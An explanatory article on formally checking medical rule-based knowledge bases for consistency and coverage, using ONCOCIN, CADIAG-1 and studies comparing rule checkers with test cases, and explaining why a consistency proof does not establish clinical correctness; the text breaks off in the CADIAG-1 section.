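# Proving a medical knowledge base consistent, and what the proof says about clinical correctness

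## What it means for medical rules to be consistent, and why that differs from being true

A medical knowledge base is a set of statements about diseases, findings and treatments, written so that a computer program can draw conclusions from them. The statements may be rules ("if the white cell count is below this level, halve the dose"), relationships between a finding and a disease, or definitions of medical terms. The program, called an inference engine, applies the statements to one patient's data and produces a diagnosis or advice. Researchers began building such systems in the 1970s and called them expert systems. Hospitals still use systems derived from them, mostly for alerts and reminders.

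Experts write the statements in a medical knowledge base, often in groups and over several years. Nobody can keep thousands of statements in mind, so some may contradict others. Since the early 1980s, computer scientists have written programs that search for such contradictions, and in some cases the programs have proved that there are none. Such a proof is exact, but people easily think it proves more than it does. What it establishes depends on a few ideas from logic, which can be explained with a knowledge base of two rules.

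### Two rules about one drug

Suppose a hospital's knowledge base holds these rules:

1. Patients with infection X get drug A.
2. Patients allergic to drug A do not get drug A.

Before a program can check the rules, someone has to translate them into a logic with exact meaning. This step is formalization. The first rule becomes "for every patient p, if p has infection X, then p gets A", and the second "for every patient p, if p is allergic to A, then p does not get A". Logicians count an if-then statement as false in one case only, when the if-part is true and the then-part is false. Three properties matter here, and a patient either has or lacks each of them, which makes eight possible kinds of patient:

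| Infection X | Allergic to A | Gets A | Rule 1 | Rule 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| yes | yes | yes | true | false |
| yes | yes | no | false | true |
| yes | no | yes | true | true |
| yes | no | no | false | true |
| no | yes | yes | true | false |
| no | yes | no | true | true |
| no | no | yes | true | true |
| no | no | no | true | true |

Both rules are true in four of the rows. The rules are consistent because both would hold if every patient belonged to one of those four kinds. The top two rows describe patients with both the infection and the allergy. For these patients, one rule is false whether or not the patient gets A. Once a nurse enters the record of such a patient, Maria, a program can derive from rule 1 that Maria gets A and from rule 2 that she does not.

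Suppose we replace drug A with sugar tablets. Patients with infection X now get sugar tablets, and patients allergic to sugar tablets do not. Only the table's column headings change. The same four rows still satisfy the rules, so the same proof shows that the rules are consistent, but following them would leave patients with infection X untreated.

Logicians describe what the table does in more general terms, using interpretations, which specify what the symbols refer to. *Hilbert on Consistency as a Guide to Mathematical Reality* (Doherty, 2017) gives the standard definition of an interpretation as a non-empty set of objects, called the domain, and a function that assigns an object to each name and assigns to each property or relation the objects that have it. A model of a set of statements is an interpretation under which all of them are true. (This sense of "model" is unrelated to AI models.)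 A set of statements is consistent, or satisfiable, if it has at least one model. It entails a conclusion if the conclusion is true in all its models.

By this definition, the two rules entail that no patient has both infection X and an allergy to A, because no surviving row contains such a patient. Whoever wrote the rules surely did not mean to assert that. A set of rules entails a conclusion exactly when the set is inconsistent, meaning it has no model, once the conclusion's negation is added. A program that can test for either entailment or consistency can therefore test for both.

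A second definition of consistency does not use models. Moser and Adlassnig (1992), in *Consistency checking of binary categorical relationships in a medical knowledge base*, call a set of formulas consistent if at least one formula cannot be derived from it. For first-order logic, the standard logic of "every" and "some", the two definitions are equivalent.

### Why truth guarantees consistency and consistency does not guarantee truth

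The swap to sugar tablets works because the proof does not depend on what the words mean. The rules can even be read as statements about whole numbers instead of patients, with "has infection X" meaning "is divisible by four", "gets A" meaning "is even" and "is allergic to A" meaning "is odd". Both rules are then true, because every number divisible by four is even and no odd number is even. The whole numbers are therefore a model of the treatment rules, so the rules are consistent.

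The mathematician David Hilbert used this technique in 1899 on the axioms of geometry, reading "point" as a pair of real numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frege-Hilbert Controversy* (2007) recounts the logician Gottlob Frege's objection that such a proof doesn't show whether the axioms are consistent given what their words mean. The entry illustrates the difference with two sentences, "Jones had a nightmare" and "Jones didn't have a dream". They are consistent in form, because they can easily be reinterpreted so that both are true, but they contradict each other in meaning, since a nightmare is a dream. Hilbert's notion prevailed, and checking programs use it. A program therefore finds no conflict between a rule that keeps penicillin from allergic patients and a rule that gives the same patients amoxicillin until someone adds the statement that amoxicillin is a penicillin.

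If every statement in a knowledge base is true of the actual patients, with all words in their ordinary meaning, then the knowledge base is consistent, because the patients and those meanings form a model, which is an interpretation under which every statement is true. Checking consistency is therefore a useful way to find errors. If a program proves that the knowledge base has no model, at least one statement, as formalized, is false of the actual patients. A proof of consistency shows only that the statements have some model, and the objects in that model may be whole numbers rather than patients.

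Treatment rules advise rather than describe, so we need to define what "true" means for them. We can count rule 1 as true if A is the right drug for every patient with infection X. The earlier argument then still holds, provided that no drug is both right and wrong for the same patient.

Frege wrote to Hilbert that true axioms cannot contradict one another. In a reply that Doherty quotes, Hilbert claimed the reverse, that if axioms do not contradict one another, then they are true and the things they define exist. Hilbert was talking about mathematics, where philosophers still argue over the claim. Patients exist whether or not anyone has written axioms about them, so the claim fails in medicine, as the sugar tablets show.

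Even the sound half of the argument does not show where the error is. Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe (1982), who built a checker for a cancer-treatment system, describe in *Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based System* how errors get in. The expert's knowledge may be incomplete, inconsistent or partly wrong. Or it may be sound but get distorted in the transfer to the computer, typically when an expert who does not understand computers works with an engineer who does not know the medicine. Spelling and syntax mistakes are also frequent. The error in the drug A pair looks like one of transfer. A doctor who states rule 1 takes for granted "unless something speaks against it", and the formalization lost that exception. But the contradiction itself does not show whether an exception was lost or the doctor was wrong, and choosing a repair (a change that removes the contradiction) takes medical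 judgment.

A knowledge base can also be consistent merely because its rules are true when they apply to no one. Both rules are true if nobody has infection X or any allergies, since their conditions are never met. Moser and Adlassnig found this problem while formalizing the relationships in a diagnostic system. Relationships that plainly clashed came out consistent, because an interpretation could assign each finding and disease to no patients. They solved it by adding statements that patients of the relevant kinds exist. In the drug example, adding "some patient has both infection X and an allergy to A" produces the contradiction before any patient record is added. Some languages for medical terminologies can't express a contradiction, so every set of statements written in them is consistent, whatever its errors.

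Moser and Adlassnig treat whether a model matches the real domain as outside consistency checking, unless someone also formalizes the domain. If the knowledge base also contains the statements "patients with infection X get only drugs that work against X" and "sugar tablets do not work against X", then treating an infected patient with sugar tablets produces a contradiction once that patient's record is entered. The more true statements a knowledge base contains, the more chances there are for a false one to contradict them. This helps only if the added statements are true, which no consistency check can establish.

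### What a contradiction does to a program

In classical logic, any statement can be proved from a contradiction. Moser and Adlassnig give a derivation that starts with "Maria gets A" and "Maria does not get A". The second statement implies "Maria does not get A, or Maria needs an amputation", since an "or" statement is true if either half is. That is equivalent to "if Maria gets A, then Maria needs an amputation". Since the first statement says that Maria gets A, it follows that she needs an amputation. The same steps can also prove that she does not need one, or prove something unrelated, such as that she is pregnant. In terms of models, any conclusion follows because an inconsistent set of statements has no model, and therefore no model in which the conclusion is false.

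In an explosive logic, a contradiction entails every statement. This is a practical danger for a theorem prover that works on hospital data, because stored information is often inconsistent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* (1996) attributes the inconsistencies to data-entry mistakes and the merging of several sources, and adds that no clean-up technique is guaranteed to remove every contradiction. The entry therefore favors a logic that is not explosive, so that hidden contradictions cannot generate spurious answers.

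Many rule engines never explode, because they do not use classical logic. *RIF Production Rule Dialect* (2012), a specification from W3C, the main standards body for the web, describes how production rules work. The engine matches the rules against the current data, selects one of the rules that apply, carries out its action, and starts again. The then-part of a production rule is an action, such as adding or deleting a fact, whereas the then-part of a logical rule is a statement. Both rules match for Maria, so the engine has to select one. According to Red Hat's *Default Conflict Resolution Strategies*, the documentation of one commercial engine, the rule with the higher priority number goes first, and the engine then prefers the most recent match. In the cancer system of Suwa and colleagues, once a rule had set a value, such as a dose, the engine tried no other rule for that value. Under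 any of these schemes Maria either gets A or does not, and the engine does not conclude that she needs an amputation.

Absurd conclusions from a theorem prover would reveal a contradiction in the rules, but a production system returns one ordinary-looking answer, which may depend on a priority number or on the order of events. W3C gives a harmless example from a shop. A "Silver" customer with $2,000 of goods qualifies for "Gold" status and also for a 5% discount. If the engine applies the discount first, the goods are worth $1,900 and the customer no longer qualifies for Gold. If the rules were about antibiotics and allergies instead, the order would determine whether Maria receives a drug that could harm her.

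Some designers deliberately rely on rule order, placing a specific rule before a general default. Preece, Shinghal and Batarekh (1992), in *Principles and practice in verifying rule-based systems*, argue that a checking tool should still warn about the overlap, because the assumption about order may be implicit and may fail when the rules are moved to another inference engine.

### Rules alone, and rules with a patient's record

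So the drug A pair is consistent by itself but produces a contradiction when Maria's record is added. It therefore matters whether a checker tests only that the rules have a model or, more strongly, that they have a model together with each record the system may receive.

Preece and colleagues made the stronger question precise. They call a set of inputs an environment, which is permissible unless it contains a combination that experts have declared impossible, such as male and pregnant. A rule base has a conflict if some permissible environment leads to an impossible set of conclusions. The two rules about drug A conflict by this definition, since a patient can have both infection X and an allergy to A. If an expert wrongly declares that the infection and the allergy never occur together, the checker will not report the conflict, but real patients can still trigger it. When rules conflict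 on a particular patient's record, the record itself may be wrong. Perhaps someone ticked the allergy box for Maria by mistake.

Some early tools fully answered neither question. CHECK, a program that engineers at Lockheed wrote in the mid-1980s, reported a conflict between two rules only if their conditions were the same and their conclusions opposite. The drug A rules have different conditions, so CHECK would not report them. Finding no conflicts proves that the rules are consistent only if the checker is complete, meaning that it finds every inconsistency of the kind it looks for.

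The obvious repair is to rewrite rule 1 so that patients with infection X get A if they are not allergic to it. The rules are then consistent with every possible record, but Maria gets no treatment because no rule specifies one for her. This is a failure of coverage, the property that some rule applies in every situation that needs a decision. The older literature calls this property completeness, and Preece and colleagues call its absence deficiency, meaning that the system reaches no final conclusion for some permissible environment. A program can look for gaps by checking whether each combination of properties has a rule, and it would find Maria's. But it can only combine properties that are already in the knowledge base. If A is dangerous for people with kidney failure and nobody thought to include kidney function, the program cannot find that gap. O'Keefe and O'Leary (1993), in *Expert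 system verification and validation*, warn that such checks can point to places where knowledge is probably missing but cannot show that the knowledge is complete.

### Whether a program can always find the answer

Whether a consistency check always gives an answer depends on the logic. Rules about one patient at a time, with properties that are either present or absent, fit into propositional logic, which joins whole statements by "and", "or", "not" and "if". The table method always gives an answer for these rules, but it can take too long because each further property doubles the number of rows. Twenty properties make about a million rows, and three hundred make more rows than there are atoms in the observable universe. Moser and Adlassnig wrote in 1992 that efficient methods for large sets of propositional formulas were either provably impossible or thought to be so. Modern solvers skip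 most of the table and often finish quickly on rules that people actually write, but in general they are only guaranteed to finish eventually.

Consistency is harder to check in full first-order logic, which can also express relations between individuals. If a set of statements is inconsistent, a program that works through all derivations, shorter ones first, will eventually reach a contradiction and stop. If the set is consistent, the program may run forever, and an observer cannot tell in general whether it is about to stop. Logicians call such a problem semi-decidable. A second program cannot confirm consistency in all the remaining cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* explains that if one mechanical method lists the members of a set and another lists everything outside it, the two together decide every case. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved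 in 1936 that no mechanical method can decide every case for first-order logic.

Searching for a small model often succeeds, but not always. One exception is this set of three statements about an epidemic: every patient fell ill later than some other patient; if one patient fell ill later than a second, and the second later than a third, then the first fell ill later than the third; and nobody fell ill later than themselves. These statements are consistent, but every model of them contains infinitely many patients, so a program that tries one finite group after another never finds a model.

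Many medical rules don't need this. The drug A rules, for example, use "every" only with properties of single patients. To check whether such rules are consistent, it is enough to consider each kind of patient, as in the table, however many patients there are. The problem is therefore decidable, which means a program can always reach the right answer in a finite time.

Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem does not rule out consistency proofs for ordinary rule bases. The theorem shows that a consistent formal system cannot prove its own consistency if one can do a certain amount of whole-number arithmetic in it, including both addition and multiplication. A program that checks drug rules is separate from those rules, so its proof comes from outside the system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the theorem leaves room for a conclusive argument made by other means, adding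 that "for many theories, this is perfectly possible".

The rules also do not contain enough arithmetic for the theorem to apply. Medical rules do use numbers, but the entry lists theories of numbers that fall outside the theorem and are decidable, such as whole numbers with addition only, which Mojżesz Presburger proved decidable in 1929, and real numbers with addition and multiplication, for which Alfred Tarski published a proof in 1948. A rule that compares a blood count with a threshold, or multiplies a dose by body weight, needs no more arithmetic than these theories provide. In practice, the obstacles to proving consistency are the number of combinations and, for the more expressive logics, the result of Church and Turing.

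### Verification and validation

Software engineers call the two kinds of question in the sugar tablet example verification and validation. Verification checks a system against a stated specification or a logical property, while validation checks whether the system does what is needed in the real setting. In *Evaluating Verification and Validation Methods in Knowledge Engineering*, Preece repeats the engineer Barry Boehm's mnemonic that verification is "building the system right" and validation is "building the right system".

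A consistency proof is a form of verification, and so is a proof that no patient with a recorded allergy to drug A ever gets the drug. A hospital would care a great deal about the allergy guarantee, but both proofs can be correct even if A is useless. O'Keefe and O'Leary explain this by noting that an expert system is both a piece of software and a simplified model of human expertise. The software can be completely verified even if the model is wrong.

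Preece doubts that a fuller specification would close the gap, because a formal specification will rarely be a complete and correct statement of what users need. Even if a hospital wrote "infection X clears up in patients who take A" into the specification, a program could not verify that by examining rules, because it is a claim about what happens in patients' bodies.

Preece calls verification objective and validation partly subjective, because validation compares formal statements with informal ones. For knowledge bases, validation often means asking whether the statements match what the experts know. Clinical correctness is a stricter standard because it requires statements and advice to agree with what is true of actual patients and good for them. An expert who reviewed the rule about sugar tablets would reject it at once. But if A were a drug that the whole profession wrongly believed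 in, the expert would approve the rule, and only evidence from patients could expose the mistake.

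## ONCOCIN: checking cancer-treatment rules for conflicts and gaps

In the early 1980s, doctors at Stanford University's Oncology Day Care Center treated some cancer patients under experimental protocols. A protocol is a detailed plan that specifies when a patient visits the clinic, which drugs and radiation the patient gets at each visit, which laboratory tests to run, and when and how to change the treatment. Doctors have to follow it closely, because otherwise nobody can compare its results with those of other protocols. Computer scientists at Stanford built an expert system, ONCOCIN, to advise the doctors on what the protocols required.

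Correct advice from ONCOCIN therefore meant primarily advice that matched the protocol. The trials were designed to test whether the protocol itself was good for patients.

*An Approach to Verifying Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based Expert System* (Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe, 1982) describes a program that checked ONCOCIN's rules while the team was still adding them. Earlier aids, such as the TEIRESIAS program for tracing a wrong answer back to a faulty rule, relied on running the system on test cases. A new system like ONCOCIN might not be able to run even simple cases until most of its rules were in place, and even hundreds of test runs can rarely guarantee a knowledge base without errors. The team therefore wanted a check that worked on the rules alone.

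### How the checker works

An ONCOCIN rule sets the value of one quantity, called a parameter, based on the values of others. For example, Rule 75 sets the current dose at 75 percent of the previous one if this is the first treatment cycle after an aborted cycle and the patient's blood counts do not warrant a reduction. Each rule also names its context, meaning the drugs, drug combinations or protocols to which it applies. Rule 75 applies to every drug in two combinations, MOPP and PAVe.

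The inference engine tries the rules for a parameter in a fixed order, one class at a time, and stops at the first rule that succeeds. It tries first the initial rules, which give a value by definition, then the normal rules, and finally the default rules, which supply the usual value if no other rule has succeeded.

The checker begins by sorting the rules into groups that set the same parameter in the same context, such as all the rules for the dose of one drug in one combination. It treats each group separately. For each group it collects every parameter that the conditions mention, lists all combinations of their values, and enters beside each combination the rules that apply and the values they set. It can do this without running ONCOCIN, because every function in a rule's condition carries a machine-readable description of when it is true. Then it searches the table for four anomalies:

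- Conflict: two rules apply in the same situation and give different results.
- Redundancy: two rules apply in the same situation and give the same result.
- Subsumption: two rules give the same result, but one has extra conditions, so the other applies whenever it does. "If the counts are low, halve the dose" subsumes "if the counts are low and the patient is over 70, halve the dose".
- Missing rule: a situation calls for a value and no rule supplies one.

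Only a conflict is a logical contradiction. A missing rule is a gap in coverage, and the other two are signs of a possible mistake.

### The cytoxan table

The published example has seven rules for the dose of cytoxan, a chemotherapy drug, in the combination CVP, measured in milligrams per square meter of body surface. A system builder had just added one rule and deleted another, and wanted to check whether the changes had introduced errors. The rules depend on whether the blood counts permit a full dose, the number of the current treatment cycle, and how many cycles have passed since significant radiation. The last two are whole numbers, but the only value that appears in the rules is 1, so the program divides each into "1" and "other". Each of the three conditions therefore has two possible values, which gives eight combinations.

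| | Counts permit unreduced dose | First cycle | First cycle after radiation | Normal rules | Default rule | Finding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C1 | yes | yes | yes | 80: 250 | 76 | |
| C2 | no | yes | yes | 667 and 67: 250, reduced for low counts | | redundancy |
| C3 | yes | yes | no | | 76 | |
| C4 | no | yes | no | | | missing rule |
| C5 | yes | no | yes | 82: 250 or the previous dose, whichever is lower | 76 | |
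| C6 | no | no | yes | 600: 250 or the previous dose, whichever is lower; 69: the same, reduced for low counts | | conflict |
| C7 | yes | no | no | | 76 | |
| C8 | no | no | no | | | missing rule |

Rules 600 and 69 conflict. For a patient in row C6 whose last dose was 200 and whose blood counts call for a cut to 75 percent, rule 600 sets the new dose at 200 and rule 69 sets it at 150. ONCOCIN would have used whichever rule it tried first. Rule 600 looks like the faulty one because it gives an unreduced dose to a patient with low counts, but that is a medical judgment.

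Rules 667 and 67 give the same dose in row C2. This redundancy is harmless while both rules stay unchanged, but if someone later lowers the dose in rule 67 and overlooks rule 667, the two rules will conflict.

Rows C4 and C8 have no rule. Both describe patients with low blood counts who have not recently had radiation. These patients need a reduced dose, but ONCOCIN had none for them. One rule with those two conditions would fill both rows, and deleting such a rule may have created the gap. For C4, the program printed a draft of the missing rule in English, with the conditions filled in and the dose left blank for the expert.

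Default rule 76 adds 50 to the previous dose whenever the counts are good. It therefore also applies in rows C1 and C5, where a normal rule sets a different dose. The checker does not report a conflict, because the engine tries a default rule only after every normal rule has failed. If the rules were read as plain logical statements, rules 76 and 80 would contradict each other for most patients in C1, so the checker's result holds only if the engine follows this order.

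### What a clean table would prove

If the experts repaired the table until each row had exactly one dose, that would prove that these rules give every patient in this context exactly one dose. The proof holds because ONCOCIN treats every value as certain and each of these patients falls into exactly one of the eight combinations. Within a single table, the checker finds every conflict and every gap.

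The normal rules in the example use four different doses: 250; 250 reduced for low counts; the lower of 250 and the previous dose; and that lower figure reduced for low counts. If any of the four may stand in any row, the number of ways to fill the table with one dose per row is

4 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 4^8 = 65,536.

All 65,536 tables are free of conflicts and gaps, so the checker gives the same result for each. At most one of them agrees with the protocol in every row. If one does, 24 others differ from it in a single row, because each of the eight rows has three possible wrong doses. One of the 65,536 tables gives the full dose of 250 to every patient with low counts and a reduced dose to every patient with good counts.

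The check still removes many bad tables. Without it, each row could hold any selection of the four doses, from none to all, which makes 16 possibilities per row and 16^8, or about 4.3 billion, for the table. Only one in 65,536 of these passes, but that still leaves 65,536 tables.

Some entries in the published tables pass the checker but look doubtful. Row C3 covers patients with good counts who are in their first cycle and have had no recent radiation. The only dose available for them comes from the default, rule 76, which adds 50 to the previous dose. The normal rules for the other first-cycle rows, C1 and C2, do not use a previous dose, presumably because a patient who is just starting has not had one. If so, rule 76 has no previous dose to add to, but the checker reports no gap because a rule exists for the row.

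Suwa and colleagues print a table for another drug, DTIC, in which the program found no problems. One rule cuts the dose to 25 percent when the white cell count is at least 1,500 and below 2,000. Another cuts it to 50 percent at somewhat higher counts, and the default in all other cases is 100 percent. Taken alone, the table gives the full dose to patients with counts under 1,500, who have the fewest white cells. The protocol presumably withheld treatment from these patients through a rule in another table. But the program checks one table at a time, and nobody had given it the constraint that a lower count should never lead to a higher dose.

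As with the overlooked kidney function in the drug A example, the table has no row for a distinction that is missing from the rules. If the protocol required a different cytoxan dose from the sixth cycle on and nobody had written a rule about it, cycle six would fall under "other" and the table could show no problems.

### Why the expert had the last word

Suwa and colleagues regarded only conflict as a guaranteed error. Redundant rules are harmless in a system that stops at the first success, but in one that adds up evidence, they count the same evidence twice. This could happen in systems built with the EMYCIN toolkit, which attached numerical weights to conclusions. In such a system, an expert may deliberately write one rule that subsumes another, so that the more specific rule adds a little extra weight. To find gaps, the checker looks for a rule for every combination of values, including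 impossible ones, such as the alcoholic infants that Suwa and colleagues mention.

They concluded that a checker should list potential errors and let an expert pick out the real ones. It should also ask the expert why an apparent error is acceptable and store the answer, so that later runs raise fewer false alarms. They had not yet built the mechanism for storing which combinations are impossible.

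The ONCOCIN team ran the checker periodically as the knowledge base grew. It found missing rules that the oncology expert had overlooked, as well as conflicts and redundancies. Most of the conflicts and redundancies arose from clerical mistakes rather than disagreements about medicine, because a rule had been given the wrong context and so was put in the wrong table. The program once proposed a rule for a meaningless combination of values. While discussing why it was meaningless, the team realized that several yes-or-no parameters could be represented as different values of a single parameter. Both the engineers and the oncologists found the tables much easier to read than a list of rules.

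This is good evidence that the checker helped its builders, but weak evidence about how many errors remained, because the team published no counts and did not report a final run in which the checker found no problems in any table. Later work on ONCOCIN returned to test cases. *Validating the Knowledge Base of a Therapy Planning System* (Shwe, Tu and Fagan, 1989) describes ScriptGen, a program that generated test data for ONCOCIN with the help of a second, parallel model of its knowledge base. A parallel model can supply an expected answer for each test, which a conflict check cannot do, but it would not reveal a mistake that its makers had copied into both versions.

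### From single tables to chains of rules

ONCOCIN's rules suited the table method because their contexts divided them into small groups. Preece and colleagues had two knowledge bases, of about 150 and 500 rules, in which more than 90 percent of the rules set the same parameter. Sorting such rules by parameter leaves most of them in one enormous table. A table for 49 parameters with three values each would need 3^49 rows, about 2.4 × 10^23.

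A separate limitation comes from checking each parameter by itself. Suppose a knowledge base has these rules:

1. Patients with fever and cough have a chest infection.
2. Patients with a chest infection get drug A.
3. Patients with an irregular heartbeat get drug B.

Suppose experts have also declared that nobody may take A and B together. ONCOCIN's checker would put the rules for A and for B in different tables and find nothing wrong with either. To find the danger, a program has to follow rules 1 and 2 back to the symptoms and compare the result with rule 3.

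CHECK, the Lockheed program that compared rules in pairs, did not do this either, but it did look for more kinds of anomaly. *Checking a Knowledge-Based System for Consistency and Completeness* (Nguyen, Perkins and colleagues, 1987) describes checks for rules that depend on one another in a circle, conditions that nothing could satisfy, and conclusions that no rule or goal used. A misspelled name often produces the last two. Nguyen and colleagues reported using CHECK on a wide variety of knowledge bases, although Preece and colleagues point out that the papers on it contain no example from a real one.

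KB-Reducer, which Ginsberg built at AT&T Bell Laboratories in 1987, does follow chains. It sorts the rules into levels, starting with those that depend only on input data, and works upward. For each conclusion it computes a label, which lists the smallest sets of input findings from which the conclusion follows. In the example above, the label for drug A is {fever, cough} and the label for drug B is {irregular heartbeat}. The program then takes conclusions that must not occur together and merges their sets. If a real patient could have all the findings in a merged set, such as {fever, cough, irregular heartbeat}, the program reports a potential contradiction.

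The method is thorough but takes a lot of computation. With n possible findings, the program might have to generate 3^n sets, because each finding may be present, absent or left out of a set. Real rule bases stay far below that limit because nobody writes rules for every combination. Still, a full check of 570 rules generated 35,000 sets and took ten hours on a workstation of the time. KB-Reducer does not look for gaps.

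COVER, by Preece's group at Concordia University in Montreal, adds a search for gaps that span whole chains of rules. It tries only combinations of parameters that existing rules connect, rather than every combination of inputs. It starts with the smallest sets and, once it finds that a set leads to no conclusion, skips larger sets that contain it. On a knowledge base of 144 rules with 49 three-valued parameters, COVER generated about 11,000 sets instead of 2.4 × 10^23. However, it may miss a gap if two parameters matter jointly and no rule connects them. Preece and colleagues accept this because COVER would otherwise report a great many gaps for combinations that would never make sense in one rule. The choice looks worse for someone who wants a proof of coverage, since a clean report from COVER shows only that there are no gaps among the combinations it tried.

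### Checkers and test cases compared

None of this shows how often a logical check catches the mistakes people actually make. In *Building the Right System Right*, Preece reviewed the five studies he knew of, only one of which included medical systems.

Kirani, Zualkernan and Tsai at the University of Minnesota compared testing methods on a system of 41 rules for diagnosing problems in computer-chip manufacturing (*Comparative evaluation of expert system testing methods*, 1992). They planted plausible faults at three stages of its development and counted how many each method found. According to Preece, the rule checker found only 38 percent of the faults planted in the specification, 27 percent of those in the design and 19 percent of those in the finished program. Test cases found more. Those chosen to cover what the system was supposed to do found 75, 92 and 62 percent at the same stages,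 and those chosen to exercise its internal parts found 54, 68 and 74 percent.

Preece did not consider this conclusive, with good reason. The system was small enough to test exhaustively, which is rarely possible in practice, and the checker compared only pairs of rules. Still, the study shows that a basic checker can miss most of the faults in a small rule base.

Rushby and Crow (1990), in *Evaluation of an Expert System for Fault Detection, Isolation, and Recovery*, looked for real mistakes instead of planted ones. They worked at the research institute SRI on a prototype of 104 rules that was meant to detect faults in the propulsive backpack that NASA astronauts used on spacewalks. By analyzing the rules and running tests, they compiled a list of eleven problems. Several were slips that a rule checker can catch, such as four facts that rules recorded and no rule ever used. Others were more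 serious:

- If none of the controls was giving a command, the program ran in an endless loop.
- If more than one was, it reported that the system was working correctly without having run any tests.
- It worked only because the inference engine happened to keep the rules in their original order, and the engine's manual warned against relying on that.

Nobody planted these faults, so nobody knows what share of the total the eleven were. Preece and Shinghal's *Foundation and Application of Knowledge Base Verification* (1994) allows a rough comparison. They ran COVER on five real systems, one of which was apparently the same backpack program. Preece lists COVER's findings for it as ten redundancies and no conflicts, loops or gaps, so COVER seems to have missed both the endless loop and the false all-clear. A false all-clear is still a conclusion, so if no other rule contradicts it, there is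 no conflict or gap to find.

COVER found far more anomalies in DISPLAN, a 350-rule health-care planning system developed by the UK's health service and already in use. It reported 40 conflicts, 17 gaps, 5 redundancies and 4 loops. Preece and Shinghal insist that anomalies are symptoms of probable errors, not errors in themselves. The 40 conflicts may also come from a much smaller number of bad rules, because one clashing pair at the end of several chains can produce a report for each chain. Preece states that COVER revealed genuine and potentially serious faults in every system he lists. The study did not run test cases for comparison, and the counts do not show whether DISPLAN had ever produced a bad plan.

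A checker can also help people who would otherwise only read through the rules. In an experiment by the company SAIC, groups of developers and domain experts searched for planted faults in two systems for nuclear power. According to Preece's summary, groups with a checking tool found almost twice as many faults as groups without one, in 18 percent less time and with half as many false alarms. Groups that used VERITE, an enhanced version of COVER, found 59 percent of the faults.

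The most informative experiment is reported in *Evaluation of Verification Tools for Knowledge-Based Systems* (1997), by Preece and two colleagues at the University of Savoie, Talbot and Vignollet. The experiment used GIBUS, a 207-rule system that monitors satellite batteries for the European Space Agency. Different people independently planted a total of 77 faults in three copies of the system. The team then applied a consistency checker, a simple completeness checker and a set of automatically generated test cases to each copy. The test cases were designed to exercise at most 46 percent of the rules, because generating more would have taken too long.

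| Kind of fault | Planted | Consistency checker | Completeness checker | Test cases | Found by any |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Editing slip | 7 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Wrong object or class | 13 | 8 | 7 | 5 | 13 |
| Wrong attribute | 12 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 10 |
| Wrong symbolic value | 14 | 9 | 6 | 5 | 13 |
| Wrong number | 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Faulty condition | 13 | 3 | 1 | 6 | 8 |
| Faulty conclusion | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
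| Deleted rule | 6 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Total | 77 | 30 | 26 | 25 | 55 |

The three methods together found 55 of the 77 faults, or 71 percent. According to the paper's breakdown, 31 of the 55 were found by only one method: 8 by the consistency checker, 13 by the completeness checker and 10 by the test cases. The two checkers alone would have found 45 faults, and the test cases alone 25. This is nearly the reverse of the Minnesota result, probably in large part because the systems and tools differed. GIBUS was too large to test exhaustively, and its consistency checker was more sophisticated.

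The checkers' results also took less time to analyze. For one copy, a person needed about two hours for the consistency checker, four hours for the completeness checker and two days for the test cases. These figures leave out the time experts would normally spend explaining what counts as consistent or complete. The team had little access to experts, so it took much of this information from the original version of GIBUS. This probably made the completeness checker look better than it otherwise would have, because it worked by comparing the role of each attribute and rule with its role in the original.

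The row for wrong numbers matters most for a system like ONCOCIN. Neither checker found any of the ten wrong numbers, and the test cases found one. A rule with a wrong number is still well formed and applies in the same situations as before, so the change need not create a conflict or a gap. If someone had typed 520 instead of 250 in cytoxan rule 80, the table would have had the same conflict, redundancy and two missing rules. Preece and colleagues note that their tools were not designed to find such faults, and that the generated tests did not try values at the thresholds in the rules, where a wrong number is most likely to show.

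Better test cases would catch more wrong numbers, but only if someone knows the correct numbers. In the GIBUS experiment, the expected answers came from the original version, so any mistake already in it counted as correct.

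## CADIAG-1: a diagnostic knowledge base made provably consistent

KB-Reducer took ten hours to check 570 rules. CADIAG-1, a diagnostic system that doctors and computer scientists in Vienna developed in the 1980s, held more than 50,000 statements. Moser and Adlassnig specified a full check of these statements in nine short lines of logic and proved that it misses no contradiction among them. They could do this because the statements were much simpler than treatment rules.

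CADIAG-1 suggested diagnoses that fit a patient's findings. It had applications in joint, digestive and liver disease (Kolarz and Adlassnig, 1986, *Problems in establishing the medical expert systems CADIAG-1 and CADIAG-2 in rheumatology*). Most of its knowledge base consisted of relationships between a finding and a disease, two findings, or two diseases. Each relationship either held or did not, with no probability attached. Several medical experts had supplied the entries, so nobody had an overview of them all. A 1987 program for checking the knowledge base missed some inconsistencies.

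### Five types of relationship

A finding is obligatory for a disease if every patient with the disease has the finding, and facultative otherwise. It is confirming if it proves the disease, and non-confirming otherwise. These two distinctions combine into four types of relationship between a finding and a disease, and a fifth type is for findings that rule the disease out.

| Type | What it states | Example from the knowledge base |
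| --- | --- | --- |
| oc (obligatory, confirming) | The finding and the disease occur in exactly the same patients. | An artificial knee joint on the X-ray, and arthroplasty (surgical rebuilding) of the knee |
| on (obligatory, non-confirming) | Every patient with the disease has the finding, but the finding also occurs without the disease. | Heberden's nodes, which are bony swellings on the fingers, and Heberden's arthrosis |
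| fc (facultative, confirming) | Every patient with the finding has the disease, but the disease also occurs without the finding. | Uric acid crystals inside cells from the joint fluid, and gout |
| ex (exclusion) | No patient has both. | A Waaler-Rose titer of 1:128, which indicates a certain antibody, and seronegative rheumatoid arthritis, the form without that antibody |
| fn (facultative, non-confirming) | The two occur together, and each also occurs without the other. | A raised erythrocyte sedimentation rate, a general sign of inflammation, and rheumatoid arthritis |

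The same types connect findings with one another. An affected hip joint, for example, is confirming for "some joint is affected".

### Why the first translation missed contradictions

The obvious way to formalize these relationships is to treat each one as a propositional logic statement about a single patient. "Crystals fc gout" becomes "if the patient has crystals, then the patient has gout". This works well for diagnosis. The program infers that a patient with crystals has gout and infers nothing about a patient without them.

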